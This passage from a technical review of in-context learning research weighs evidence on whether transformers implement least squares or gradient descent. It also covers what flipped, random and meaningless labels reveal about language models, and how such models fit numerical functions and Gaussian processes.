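Even on prompts from the training subspace, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's once there were enough examples to determine the function. Hill and colleagues consider this result more fundamental than any of the results under distribution shift.

This refutes the claim that the transformer computes least squares exactly on its own training distribution, but it shows little about how different the transformer's procedure is. On noiseless data, the only error in least squares comes from computer rounding, so almost any approximation will have errors orders of magnitude larger. Even ridge regression, a close relative of least squares, did.

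In a 2024 workshop paper, *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found a similar limit. Their transformers' squared error levelled off near 10⁻⁵ (a typical error of about 0.003), even when the examples fully determined the weights. Gradient descent's squared error was nine orders of magnitude lower. The deepest transformers in their 2025 paper reached about 10⁻⁸, so 10⁻⁵ is not a limit for all transformers.

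In the later paper, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause by training transformers on three simple operations that gradient descent needs. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers between positions and to apply linear maps with a squared error of about 10⁻⁸. Even an eight-layer transformer only got the error down to 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers. They also proved that a single-head layer of softmax attention can't square every possible input exactly.

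The way a network is trained can also be an obstacle. Liu and colleagues trained networks made of gated convolutions, which can multiply exactly, but with the usual training these did no better than transformers. For the simpler task of computing a single gradient step, the researchers traced the limit mainly to random variation between small training batches. A plateau in the error may therefore reflect how researchers trained the network as much as which procedure it learned.

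### A ceiling on the predictions

Naim and colleagues trained more than 30 small models on functions of the form ax + b. When they widened the range of the functions, the models all failed in a similar way. Each model had limits that its predictions did not exceed, which the researchers call boundary values.

The pattern is easiest to see in models trained on values of a, b and x drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, so that outputs in training can't exceed 30 (5 × 5 + 5) or fall below −30. The researchers gave the largest of these models examples of f(x) = 9x. It predicted well when the correct answer lay between −30 and 30. Just beyond that range its predictions stayed at about 30 or −30, and much further out they became erratic.

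Linear regression would continue the line. Naim and colleagues propose that their models instead interpolate between stored examples, though they acknowledge they have not shown this. The example is weaker evidence against regression than it first appears, because the model followed a function with a slope of 9 across the whole range of familiar outputs, even though no training function had that slope. So the limit seems to depend more on the size of the numbers than on which functions the model was trained on.

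Networks with the GPT-2 design rescale the final vector to a standard size before the readout, so once the weights are fixed, no prompt can push the prediction beyond a certain value. Training affects where this ceiling lies but can't remove it. We can therefore conclude without an experiment that no such network can compute least squares for outputs of every size. The ceiling doesn't explain the erratic predictions, however, which occur when the examples in the prompt are themselves far outside the training range.

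### Can a procedure hold only on its training range?

Defenders of the algorithmic account can reply that a transformer may have learned an approximate version of least squares or gradient descent that works only for prompts like those in training. Two results show that this can happen.

Liu and colleagues trained two networks without softmax attention, one using gated convolutions and the other linear attention, to output a single step of gradient descent. On the training distribution, both did this with a squared error of about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The researchers then applied each network repeatedly, using its outputs as the gradient steps. On problems outside the training distribution, the gated-convolution network remained far more accurate than an ordinary transformer. The linear-attention network did almost as badly as the transformer, and its estimates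 eventually diverged, despite its accuracy on the training distribution.

A theoretical result from Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, makes the same point for a network simple enough to analyse by hand. It has one attention layer, and every input is one of K vectors at right angles to each other. The correct answer to a query is therefore the output of any example with the same input. The model predicts a weighted average of the outputs in the prompt, and the weight on example i is proportional to

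exp(xᵢᵀ Q x_query)

where Q is a learned matrix. Training makes this weight large when the two inputs are equal, so the model looks up the matching example.

If the test inputs are orthogonal to all the training inputs, xᵢᵀ Q x_query is zero for every example, so all examples get equal weight. The prediction is then the average of their outputs, which is no better than guessing. Looking up a match is a procedure that would work for any set of inputs, and the model does follow it on its training inputs. Its failure on other inputs is not evidence that it doesn't look up matches on the training inputs.

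The reply is therefore sound, but defenders ought to state the claimed range before the test, because no failure can count against a claim whose range shrinks every time a model fails. By restricting the range, they also lose the ability to predict what the model will do on prompts nobody has tried, which is the most useful consequence of saying that it runs a known algorithm.

### Is imprecise arithmetic a different algorithm?

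A transformer with a squared error of 10⁻⁸ might still run gradient descent, just as a pocket calculator that rounds to eight digits still adds. This reasoning seems right about the plateaus, since it would be odd to define an algorithm so strictly that only perfect arithmetic counted.

Imprecision explains the other failures less easily. In the 2025 experiments, the squared error grew far more than 100-fold when the outputs grew tenfold, which ordinary rounding doesn't explain. Imprecision could explain it if the network multiplied accurately only for numbers of the sizes seen in training, but that again means the procedure holds only on its training range. The failure in the orthogonal subspace is even harder to explain this way, because the inputs there are the same size as in training.

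### How much does broader training help?

If the limits come from training, broader training should shift them. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the scale of the inputs. When transformers were trained at one scale, their errors grew rapidly as the researchers tested scales further from it, up to 10 times the original. A transformer trained on inputs multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 deteriorated much less.

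Naim and colleagues' results are more mixed. They tested models on functions whose coefficients had a standard deviation of 10, with inputs between −1 and 1. Always predicting zero gave an average squared error of 129. A six-layer model trained on standard normal values had an error of 50, and the same design trained on values from −5 to 5 had an error of 15. The more broadly trained model was slightly less accurate on small coefficients, where its error was 0.02 and the other model's rounded to zero. The researchers describe a dilemma between precision and generality. But a 12-layer model with the same broader training had an error of 64 on the test with a standard deviation of 10, so broad training doesn't reliably produce robustness.

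*Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is one of two papers from that year that might seem to show that transformers are more robust than this, but its experiments on inputs trained and tested each model on the same distribution. The paper replaced the usual normal distributions of weights, inputs and noise with others, some of them heavily skewed or prone to extreme values, and reports that transformers matched or outperformed least squares and other standard methods throughout. The results for inputs show that the training method works for many distributions, but not whether a trained model can cope with one it has never met.

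Their clearest gain over least squares has a similarly simple explanation. When the weights come from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, guessing 1 for every weight before seeing any examples gives half the expected squared error of least squares, which starts from zero. A transformer trained only on such weights can learn this average during training, so it doesn't need to infer the distribution from the prompt, as Cao and colleagues suggest it does.

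They also conclude that transformers adapt to unusual noise despite training on squared error. But when they compared noise types, they trained and evaluated the models on absolute error, which suits several of those types better. The comparison therefore can't show that a model trained on squared error adapts in this way.

Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which each input resembles the ones before it. For a simplified form of attention and weak correlations, they derived how many independent examples a correlated prompt is worth:

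ℓ_eff = ℓ (1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

Here ℓ is the number of examples, ρ is the variance of the noise, and k₂ measures the correlation, rising from 1 when the inputs are independent. If the correlation is 0.61 between neighbouring inputs and fades with distance, and ρ is 0.01, then k₂ is about 2.15 and 128 examples are about as useful as 60 independent ones. When the query was also correlated with the examples, the error fell, especially in models with softmax attention. But Letey and colleagues trained their models on correlated prompts as well, so their results don't show how a model trained on independent inputs would perform on correlated ones.

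So neither paper contradicts Hill and colleagues. The best evidence that broader training helps is still the experiment with several input scales, but it covers only one kind of shift.

### Which claims survive?

The failures bear very differently on claims that researchers often express in the same words.

| Claim about transformers trained on linear functions | Status |
|---|---|
| They compute least squares exactly on every prompt | Refuted by new directions, larger numbers and the ceiling on predictions |
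| They compute it exactly on prompts like those in training | Refuted by the errors that remain when the examples determine the function |
| They approximate ordinary least squares whatever the training distribution | Refuted by models that exploit restricted or skewed weights |
| They approximate the Bayes predictor for their training distribution, on prompts from it | Survives, to limited precision |
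| They do so by an approximate form of gradient descent or another least-squares procedure | Neither refuted nor confirmed |

Hill and colleagues' title is therefore correct if "least squares" means the exact formula applied to the raw inputs. They also make the broader claim that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules are "incapable of explaining" how transformers generalise. This is true of any such rule applied to the raw inputs of every prompt, but not of a rule that the network applies to its own learned version of the inputs, because that rule could work well on familiar directions and fail on the rest.

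## What do changed labels and ambiguous examples show about language models?

A language model's correct answers are hard to interpret because nobody knows which tasks appeared in its training text. If a model labels a new film review correctly after 16 labelled ones, it may have learned the rule from those examples, or the examples may only have shown that the task is sentiment classification, which the model could already do. Accuracy on ordinary prompts can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers change the labels or choose examples that fit more than one rule.

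### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two possibilities names. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and the labels, and then applies what it knows from training. It makes no difference which label stands next to which input:

p(y | query, input-label pairs) = p(y | query, inputs, labels)

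In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the pairs. The table gives the expected answers for the query "a wonderful film".

| Labels in the examples | Recognition only | Learning from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Positive |
| Random (positive or negative by coin toss) | Positive | No consistent rule to learn |
| Flipped (negative for good reviews) | Positive | Negative |
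| Meaningless (foo for good reviews, bar for bad ones) | Foo or bar, at chance | Foo |

Ambiguous examples can reveal a preference that the model had before it was given the prompt. If every positive review in the prompt is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, the examples fit both a rule based on sentiment and a rule based on subject, so the model's choice between them reflects that preference.

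A model could use the pairs to pick one of many mappings stored from training, as the memorising predictor does for regression. This case falls between the two definitions, because the model would pass a test of task learning even though its mapping was not new. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition. Changing the labels can therefore show whether a model uses the pairs, but not whether the mapping is new to it.

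### Random labels

The best-known result in 2022 favoured recognition. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones from the same set. They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3), on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples. They obtained each model's answers in two ways, by taking either the label that was most probable given the query or the label that made the query most probable.

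Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes usually had a larger effect. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text reduced performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mostly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

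*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) reached a similar conclusion theoretically. It found that if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, in-context learning is more a matter of identifying a task than of learning it. This result depends largely on the assumption that the tasks to be identified are already in the mixture.

The experiment is good evidence that models can recognise tasks without correct pairs, but much weaker evidence that they ignore the pairs when these are correct. Suppose a learner considers only the usual mapping and the flipped one, starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the usual mapping, and assumes that one label in ten is wrong. Each example that fits the usual mapping multiplies the odds by 9, and each one that fits the flipped mapping divides them by 9. With 16 random labels, these changes mostly cancel, and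 the learner keeps the usual mapping in about 96% of prompts. With 16 flipped labels, the odds end up at nearly two billion to one against the usual mapping. A test with random labels would therefore hardly show that this learner uses every pair.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that the size of the effect of random labels also depends on the metric. If random labels reduce the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same because that answer is still the most probable. They therefore recorded probabilities as well as accuracy, at every context length that fitted the models' windows, for LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks.

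Where a model did better than chance with correct labels, it almost always did worse with random ones. The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, did worse on all nine tasks. On film reviews its average log likelihood fell by 0.51, so the typical probability of the right label fell by about 40%. Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect: they didn't measure probabilities, they used only 16 examples, all but one of their models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and some models may have performed close to chance even with correct labels. Min and colleagues report that three of their models performed near chance on many classification datasets when predicting labels directly.

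The drop in probability shows that the models use the pairs, but not that they would have learned the mapping from correct pairs alone, since a learner that noticed the labels were unreliable would also become less confident. Recognition also contributes, because the probabilities of some small Falcon models improved with random labels.

Random labels are also harmless only if the right answer appears among them. *In-Context Fixation* (Ming Liu, 2026) gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and 0% with eight "cat" labels. When Liu used five different nonsense words as labels, four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those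 words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

Liu considers the nonsense result inconsistent with Bayesian accounts because a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. But eight nonsense labels are quite informative about which words count as answers. A learner that had never seen "dog" as a label would have little reason to predict it. As Liu notes, identical labels are also evidence for a task whose answer is always the same. The experiments support Min and colleagues' finding that the set of labels matters, and show that it can outweigh a familiar meaning.

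### Flipped labels

When the labels are flipped, recognising a task and learning it from the examples lead to opposite answers. Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in six two-class tasks in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), using 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly would score close to 0%.

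The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, which means it gave the flipped answer 77.5% of the time. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy changed little and often stayed above 50%, even with every label flipped. The researchers concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges in large models.

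Their evidence for the role of size is less clear than this suggests. GPT-3 fell only to chance, and the researchers count all its versions as "small" because they behave alike, although the largest has 175 billion parameters. If behaviour decides which models count as large, the finding that only large models flip is weak evidence that size matters. Training also matters, since the versions of PaLM that Google trained on instructions never fell below chance, whatever their size.

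Kossen and colleagues, by contrast, found that small models did change their predictions in response to flipped labels. Accuracy on the flipped rule rose well above chance, but the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap had stopped shrinking by the time the context was full. Kossen and colleagues inferred that preferences from training have an effect that no number of examples can remove. This inference is speculative because the models could not take longer prompts, so the gap could not be measured with more examples.

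Experiments with newer models give some reason to doubt it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that, in a flipped-label test on financial news with three possible labels, the model came to give flipped answers but needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it compares, some with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on a text in the prompt.

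In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) argues, to the contrary, that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero in eight models. This rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped label. No prediction can match both, so the rate would be zero even for a model that flipped every answer.

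The accuracies in the same paper are more useful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so it gave the flipped answer slightly more than half the time in the second case. A single flipped example lowered accuracy on the sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with over 40 for eight. The model was clearly using the input-label pairs, and its behaviour was still changing when the examples ran out. Eight examples are too few to show that it could never learn the flipped rule.

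### Meaningless labels

With labels such as foo and bar, a model can't use the meaning of the label words, but it also doesn't have to override what it has learned about them. Wei and colleagues found that switching to such labels reduced accuracy only a little in large models and much more in small ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion. Instruction training raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with these unrelated labels by 9.6 points, although it had made it harder for models to follow flipped labels.

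Pan and colleagues compared meaningless labels with correct and random ones on 16 datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The meaningless labels were numbers, letters or symbols. They were assigned afresh for every prompt, because the team had found that even "0" tends to have negative associations.

With random labels, even the smallest models performed above chance, but performance barely rose with model size or more examples. It rose steeply with both when the labels were meaningless, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their performance with ordinary labels. Pan and colleagues took the random-label results to measure recognition and the meaningless-label results to measure learning, and concluded that only learning improves with scale. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*,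 Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) later measured how both abilities develop during training and found that they compete.

The results with freshly drawn labels are strong evidence that large models use the input-label pairs, since nothing else in the prompt shows which number goes with which class. But the models may have very little to learn, because a model that already has a concept of sentiment only has to find out which of two labels means positive, and one example is enough for that.

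A stricter test needs a rule that is also new. Kossen and colleagues used private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. The messages can't have been in the training text, and general knowledge about writing doesn't reveal these two people's habits. All but one of the models did better than chance, and the larger Llama 2 models did better than the smaller ones. These results are some of the clearest evidence that language models learn an unfamiliar mapping from examples, but they don't show what the models learned. It could be a rule about style or just the similarity between a query and earlier messages.

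*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) can show more about what a model has learned, because its inputs are pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, which are few enough to test in full. A straight line divides the 10,000 possible pairs into two classes, labelled Baz and Rud. The researchers gave Llama3-8B up to 200 examples per class, then recorded its answer for every pair, which gives a complete map of the function the model had inferred from that prompt.

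The model learned the task, but it did best when the line was horizontal, vertical or at 45 degrees, where the label depends only on which number is larger. The line that best fitted its answers was too steep when the true angle was 30 degrees and too shallow when it was 60 degrees. With few examples, the model also tended to give the same label to inputs that shared a number with an earlier example. Qwen and Gemma models showed similar patterns.

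These errors are more informative than the accuracy because they show that the model's answers depend on the new rule but are also biased towards comparisons that are common in text. The model seems to learn a new boundary from a starting point biased towards familiar ones, much like the bias of the small transformers in earlier experiments towards functions that were common in their training. A strict division between recognising and learning therefore doesn't describe this behaviour well.

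### Examples that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured such preferences directly. Each prompt had 16 examples, labelled 0 or 1, in which two features predicted the label equally well. One was the feature that the dataset was built for, such as sentiment, and the other was an alternative, such as the subject of the review, its length or its final punctuation mark. The test queries were 1,200 texts on which the two features disagreed. For a feature h and the model's answers f, the researchers computed

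h-accuracy = the share of test queries x for which f(x) = h(x)

The two h-accuracies add up to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that the model has no overall preference.

The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3: davinci, trained only on text, and text-davinci-002, also trained to follow instructions. Both had a strong bias towards sentiment over the alternatives. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, davinci's answers tended to match the alternative. For example, they matched the source of the text (government documents or fiction) on 87.9% of queries, compared with 28.7% for text-davinci-002.

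All 16 examples fit both rules, so neither answer is a mistake. The preference could be a habit from training, but davinci may also have been poor at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that case, the source of the text was the only rule it could apply.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the alternative feature. The table gives the average percentage of queries on which the models followed it.

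| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| An explanation after each example input | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Half the examples replaced by ones that fit only this feature | 65.5 | 51.6 |

In the last row, the alternative rule fits all 16 examples and the original rule fits only 8, which is no better than chance. A learner that chose the rule with the fewest errors would always follow the alternative. Text-davinci-002 followed it only about half the time, and well-chosen label words worked slightly better than the eight examples that contradicted the original rule. The models used the pairs but gave them far less weight than conventional learning algorithms would. Some of the alternative rules, such as those based on text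 length, may also have been hard for the models to detect.

### Formal tasks with many examples

These experiments used everyday language, so a model can draw on what it knows about the inputs even when the labels are new. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is the largest recent attempt to remove that help. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine formal tasks, which include deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a path through a maze is valid. Small random programs generated the data.

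De Wynter tested models on prompts containing between 0 and 100 examples. Some prompts had no instructions, some described the task, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some replaced the description with random words. De Wynter gave 5% of the data wrong labels, which limits a model that has learned the task to about 95% accuracy. Each model made 1.89 million test predictions.

The table gives accuracies for five of the tasks. The first column of figures shows the average across models, with the type of prompt and number of examples that worked best. The last column shows the accuracy of the best of three conventional learners: nearest neighbours, a decision tree and a small neural network.

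| Task | Average over models | Best model | Best conventional learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Contains the pattern abcabb | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| One string reverses another | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Result of a series of stack operations | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Final balance of a vending machine | 81 | 94 | 84 |

More examples helped with every kind of prompt, and average accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than most earlier studies had used. Results differed widely between similar tasks. The models nearly solved the pattern task, but their best average on checking maze paths was only 63%. When they had to calculate the vending machine's balance instead of checking it, their best average was 16%.

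De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. The improvement with more examples supports the claim that it is learning. The lowest scores are harder to interpret because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. With two examples and no instructions, the models averaged about 20% on several yes-or-no tasks, where guessing would give 50%. They must often have answered in the wrong format, which is different from failing to learn the rule.

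The comparison with conventional learners is also uneven. Those learners could train on 2,000 examples, while a prompt held at most 100. But the language models had been pretrained, and many prompts described the task.

The claim about robustness rests on tests with data from increasingly different distributions. Accuracy fell in these tests, most of all for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. If the average slopes are read as points per step between the five test sets, accuracy fell by a total of roughly 2 points for prompts with examples alone and 6 points for step-by-step prompts. These falls are small, but averages over tasks and numbers of examples can hide larger ones.

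De Wynter's definition of learning is also strict. It requires a learner to succeed on test data from any distribution, whereas PAC learning, the standard theory it adapts, uses test data from the same distribution as the learner's examples. Conventional learning algorithms also got worse on every task but one when the distribution changed, so failure by this standard doesn't separate language models from them. The study left out models trained to reason before they answer, so its accuracies are a poor guide to most current systems.

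### Prompt wording, example order and contamination

Many of these results have other possible explanations. The wording of a prompt can favour one outcome before the model reaches any example. Krishna Kumar's prompts began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of a review, and kept that instruction when the labels were flipped. A correct answer then followed the instruction even though it contradicted the examples. The model may therefore have resisted flipping partly because of the instruction rather than the meaning of the label words.

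With de Wynter's random-word instructions, accuracy started very low but came close to that of meaningful instructions as the number of examples grew. The wording of instructions therefore seems to matter most in prompts with few examples, which most of the label experiments used.

The order of the examples can matter even more. Confavreux and colleagues found that when the labels in a prompt strictly alternated between class 1 and class 2, Llama3-8B continued the pattern and assigned every query to class 1, including inputs that the same prompt had labelled as class 2. A researcher who alternated the classes to keep a prompt balanced could wrongly conclude that the model cannot learn a rule that it learns easily from the same number of examples in random order. A repeating pattern of eight labels had little or no effect.

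De Wynter found that shuffling the examples made little difference, but Kossen and colleagues found a strong effect of position. When they switched from ordinary to flipped labels halfway through a prompt, the models favoured the rule whose examples were closer to the query. The two findings are compatible, because shuffling examples that all follow one rule doesn't change which rule the last ones support.

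Contamination, the presence of test material in the training text, is the hardest problem to rule out. Many of the datasets in these experiments had been public for years. A model that had memorised their answers would do well with correct labels and nearly as well with random ones, as would a model that had recognised the task. Memorised answers can't explain success when the researcher assigns labels afresh in each prompt or tests the model on private messages.

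Newly generated data prevent a model from recalling answers, but not from recognising the task. De Wynter argues that good results on several tasks, including checking for an even number of zeros, point to an ability to simulate simple machines rather than to contamination. But that check is a textbook exercise, and many of the prompts described it in words. The rule may have appeared many times in the models' training data even if these strings did not.

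Artificial languages offer more control because researchers can change the symbols while keeping the rules. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with 18 open models. Their in-context performance depended on which tokens the language used, while models fine-tuned on the same languages were largely unaffected. Pan and colleagues had found a milder effect, with numbers and letters working better as labels than symbols such as @ and #. If models used only the pattern of the examples, they would do equally well with any set of symbols. What they learn from a prompt evidently also depends on how familiar its tokens are.

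## Can language models fit numerical functions, and are they Bayesian?

Researchers can use numerical functions to give language models the same kind of task they give small transformers trained from scratch. Unlike the small transformers, a language model has to read the numbers as text, and its developers did not train it specifically for this task.

### Early tests on GPT-3

In 2022, one experimenter ran a set of informal tests on GPT-3, starting with the Iris dataset, which lists four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Copies of the dataset are all over the internet, so the experimenter disguised it by multiplying every measurement by 14, adding 6 and rounding. Each prompt contained 75 flowers labelled by species, and GPT-3 had to classify the other 75. Over five random splits, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, was right 95.73% of the time. Nearest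 neighbours scored the same, and logistic regression, which separates classes with straight boundaries, scored 96.26%. Memorisation probably doesn't explain GPT-3's accuracy, because the results hardly changed when each measurement had its own random transformation. But the three scores differ by at most two flowers out of 375, so this test can't show which algorithm GPT-3 resembles.

The experimenter then made up nine two-class problems with two inputs each. In some of them, no straight line can separate the classes. Each prompt had 50 examples. One comparison method was a simple text rule, in which an example counts as a vote for its class if its numbers have the same tens digits as the query's.

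| Learner | Average accuracy on nine problems (%) | Accuracy on a problem with no straight boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 82 | 90 |
| Logistic regression | 62 | 48 |
| Matching tens digits | 67 | 42 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 76 | 70 |
| GPT-3 with letters instead of digits | 62 | 49 |

GPT-3 did much better than logistic regression and digit matching on the problem in the last column, so neither describes its predictions well.

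For the last row, the experimenter replaced each digit with a random letter, using the same code throughout. A learner that treated digits as arbitrary symbols would do equally well with the letters, since they carry the same information. GPT-3 did much worse, which suggests that it uses what it has learned about the size of numbers. Letters also split into tokens differently from digits, which could have lowered its score, but putting spaces between the letters only raised the average from 59% to the 62% in the table.

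In the regression tests, GPT-3 could sometimes continue a trend beyond its examples. Given 15 very noisy examples of y = −22x + 45, it made good predictions even outside their range. A nearest-neighbours method can't do this because it only averages outputs from the examples. GPT-3 extrapolated one quadratic function well but failed on another.

The experimenter called the work exploratory and discouraged readers from drawing conclusions about what GPT-3 was doing. The nine problems differed in difficulty, so the average result means little, and the regression tests were a few unsystematic examples. The tests recorded only the most probable answer. They showed no noticeable difference between the versions with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

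### Later models against standard methods

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, made a more systematic comparison using 12 later models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each prompt had 50 examples, and they repeated each test 100 times. In one test the functions were linear with three inputs, only one of which affected the output. Claude 3 Opus had an average absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression and 2.26 for GPT-4. Gradient boosting and random forests, which both combine many decision trees, had errors of 2.58 and 5.32.

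Linear regression would have no error on exact data, but the researchers rounded the inputs to two decimals. With weights averaging 50, rounding shifts the output by about 0.125 on average, so Claude 3 Opus's error was close to the lowest possible. Beating random forests is less impressive, because they build functions out of flat steps and approximate a slope poorly from 50 examples.

Several models also did well on nonlinear functions. The researchers invented five new ones in case the training text contained the standard benchmarks. On one of these,

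y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100)

eight of the ten most accurate methods were language models. The models struggled with functions computed by random neural networks, though they generally still did better than simple guesses such as the average output.

Vacareanu and colleagues infer that the models use something more sophisticated than such guesses. That is a safe conclusion, but many algorithms could produce low error. The models' explanations of their answers don't reliably show which algorithm they used, because those explanations were sometimes inconsistent with their predictions.

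### Functions drawn from Gaussian processes

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out what kind of function a language model expects. They drew their test functions from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel determines how strongly two outputs are correlated, given the distance δ between their inputs. With a length scale of 1, the two kernels in the study give these correlations:

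smooth (squared exponential): exp(−δ²/2)

rough (Matérn ½): exp(−δ)

At a distance of 0.1, the correlation is 0.995 for the smooth kernel and 0.905 for the rough one. Functions from the smooth kernel therefore change very little over short distances, while functions from the rough kernel are jagged everywhere. A longer length scale makes the functions vary more slowly.

Gaussian processes are convenient for testing because their Bayes predictor has a formula. With noise of variance σ², it predicts the output at a query x with mean μ and variance v:

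μ = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

v = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

K contains the kernel values between pairs of example inputs, k contains those between the examples and the query, and k(x, x) is the kernel's value at distance zero.

The researchers drew 200 functions from each of four kernels, one smooth and one rough at length scales of 1 and 8. They gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy examples of each function. They plotted the models' errors with a lower reference curve, the error of Gaussian process regression with the correct kernel, and an upper one, the expected error of a learner that copies the output of the nearest example.

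The Qwen-3 models' errors were generally close to the lower curve and well below the upper one. Performance improved from 8 billion to 14 billion parameters, but not significantly from 14 billion to 32 billion. Other model families did less well. Among the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter one beat the upper curve, and only occasionally.

Akata and colleagues conclude that the Qwen-3 models do not simply recall earlier outputs. However, the upper curve is easy to beat with the paper's variances of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. A learner that copies the nearest output also copies its noise, so its expected squared error is at least 0.002. A model that always answers zero has an expected squared error of exactly 0.002, so it could match or beat the upper curve while ignoring every example. Closeness to the lower curve is better evidence that the models learn from the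 examples.

### Do language models prefer rough functions?

To measure the models' bias, the researchers scored each answer ŷ by its log-likelihood under Gaussian processes with different kernels:

score = −½ log(2πv) − (ŷ − μ)²/(2v)

They used the kernel with the highest average score to approximate the model's bias. For functions of one input, the Qwen-3 models scored highest under the rough kernel and lowest under the smooth one, whichever kernel the functions came from. This suggested that language models are biased towards rough functions, whereas people tend to expect smooth ones.

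The researchers then ran the same analysis on Gaussian processes, whose bias they knew. When a smooth Gaussian process predicted smooth functions, its predictions also scored much higher under the rough kernel than under the smooth one. The test would therefore have classified a smooth bias as a rough one.

They attribute this to the greater variance of predictions under rough kernels. Suppose that both kernels predict a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the smooth kernel and 0.5 for the rough one. An answer of 0.3 scores −3.1 under the smooth kernel and −0.4 under the rough one, because the rough kernel penalises large misses less. Here, any answer more than about 0.18 from the mean scores higher under the rough kernel. The higher score is not evidence of a preference for rough functions, since both kernels predict the same mean.

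The language models missed by far more than this. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on smooth functions was about −6,390 under the smooth kernel with length scale 8, which corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) miss of more than 100 standard deviations. When misses are this large, the scores reflect how heavily each kernel penalises errors more than they reflect the model's inductive biases.

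Greater variance can't fully explain the control, though. If the smooth process had been scored by an identical process, its mean would have matched perfectly, and the narrower distribution would have scored higher. The predicting and scoring processes must therefore have differed in some other way. According to the paper, the scoring kernels had an output variance of 1, compared with 0.001 for the functions, and this mismatch may have contributed.

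To correct for the difference in variance, the researchers added the same extra variance τ² to every kernel's predictions, estimating it from all the errors together. In the example, τ² = 0.25 changes the scores to −0.42 under the smooth kernel and −0.66 under the rough one, which reverses their order. The correction also changed the language models' results, so that their answers were more likely under smoother kernels in some cases, depending on which functions they had to predict.

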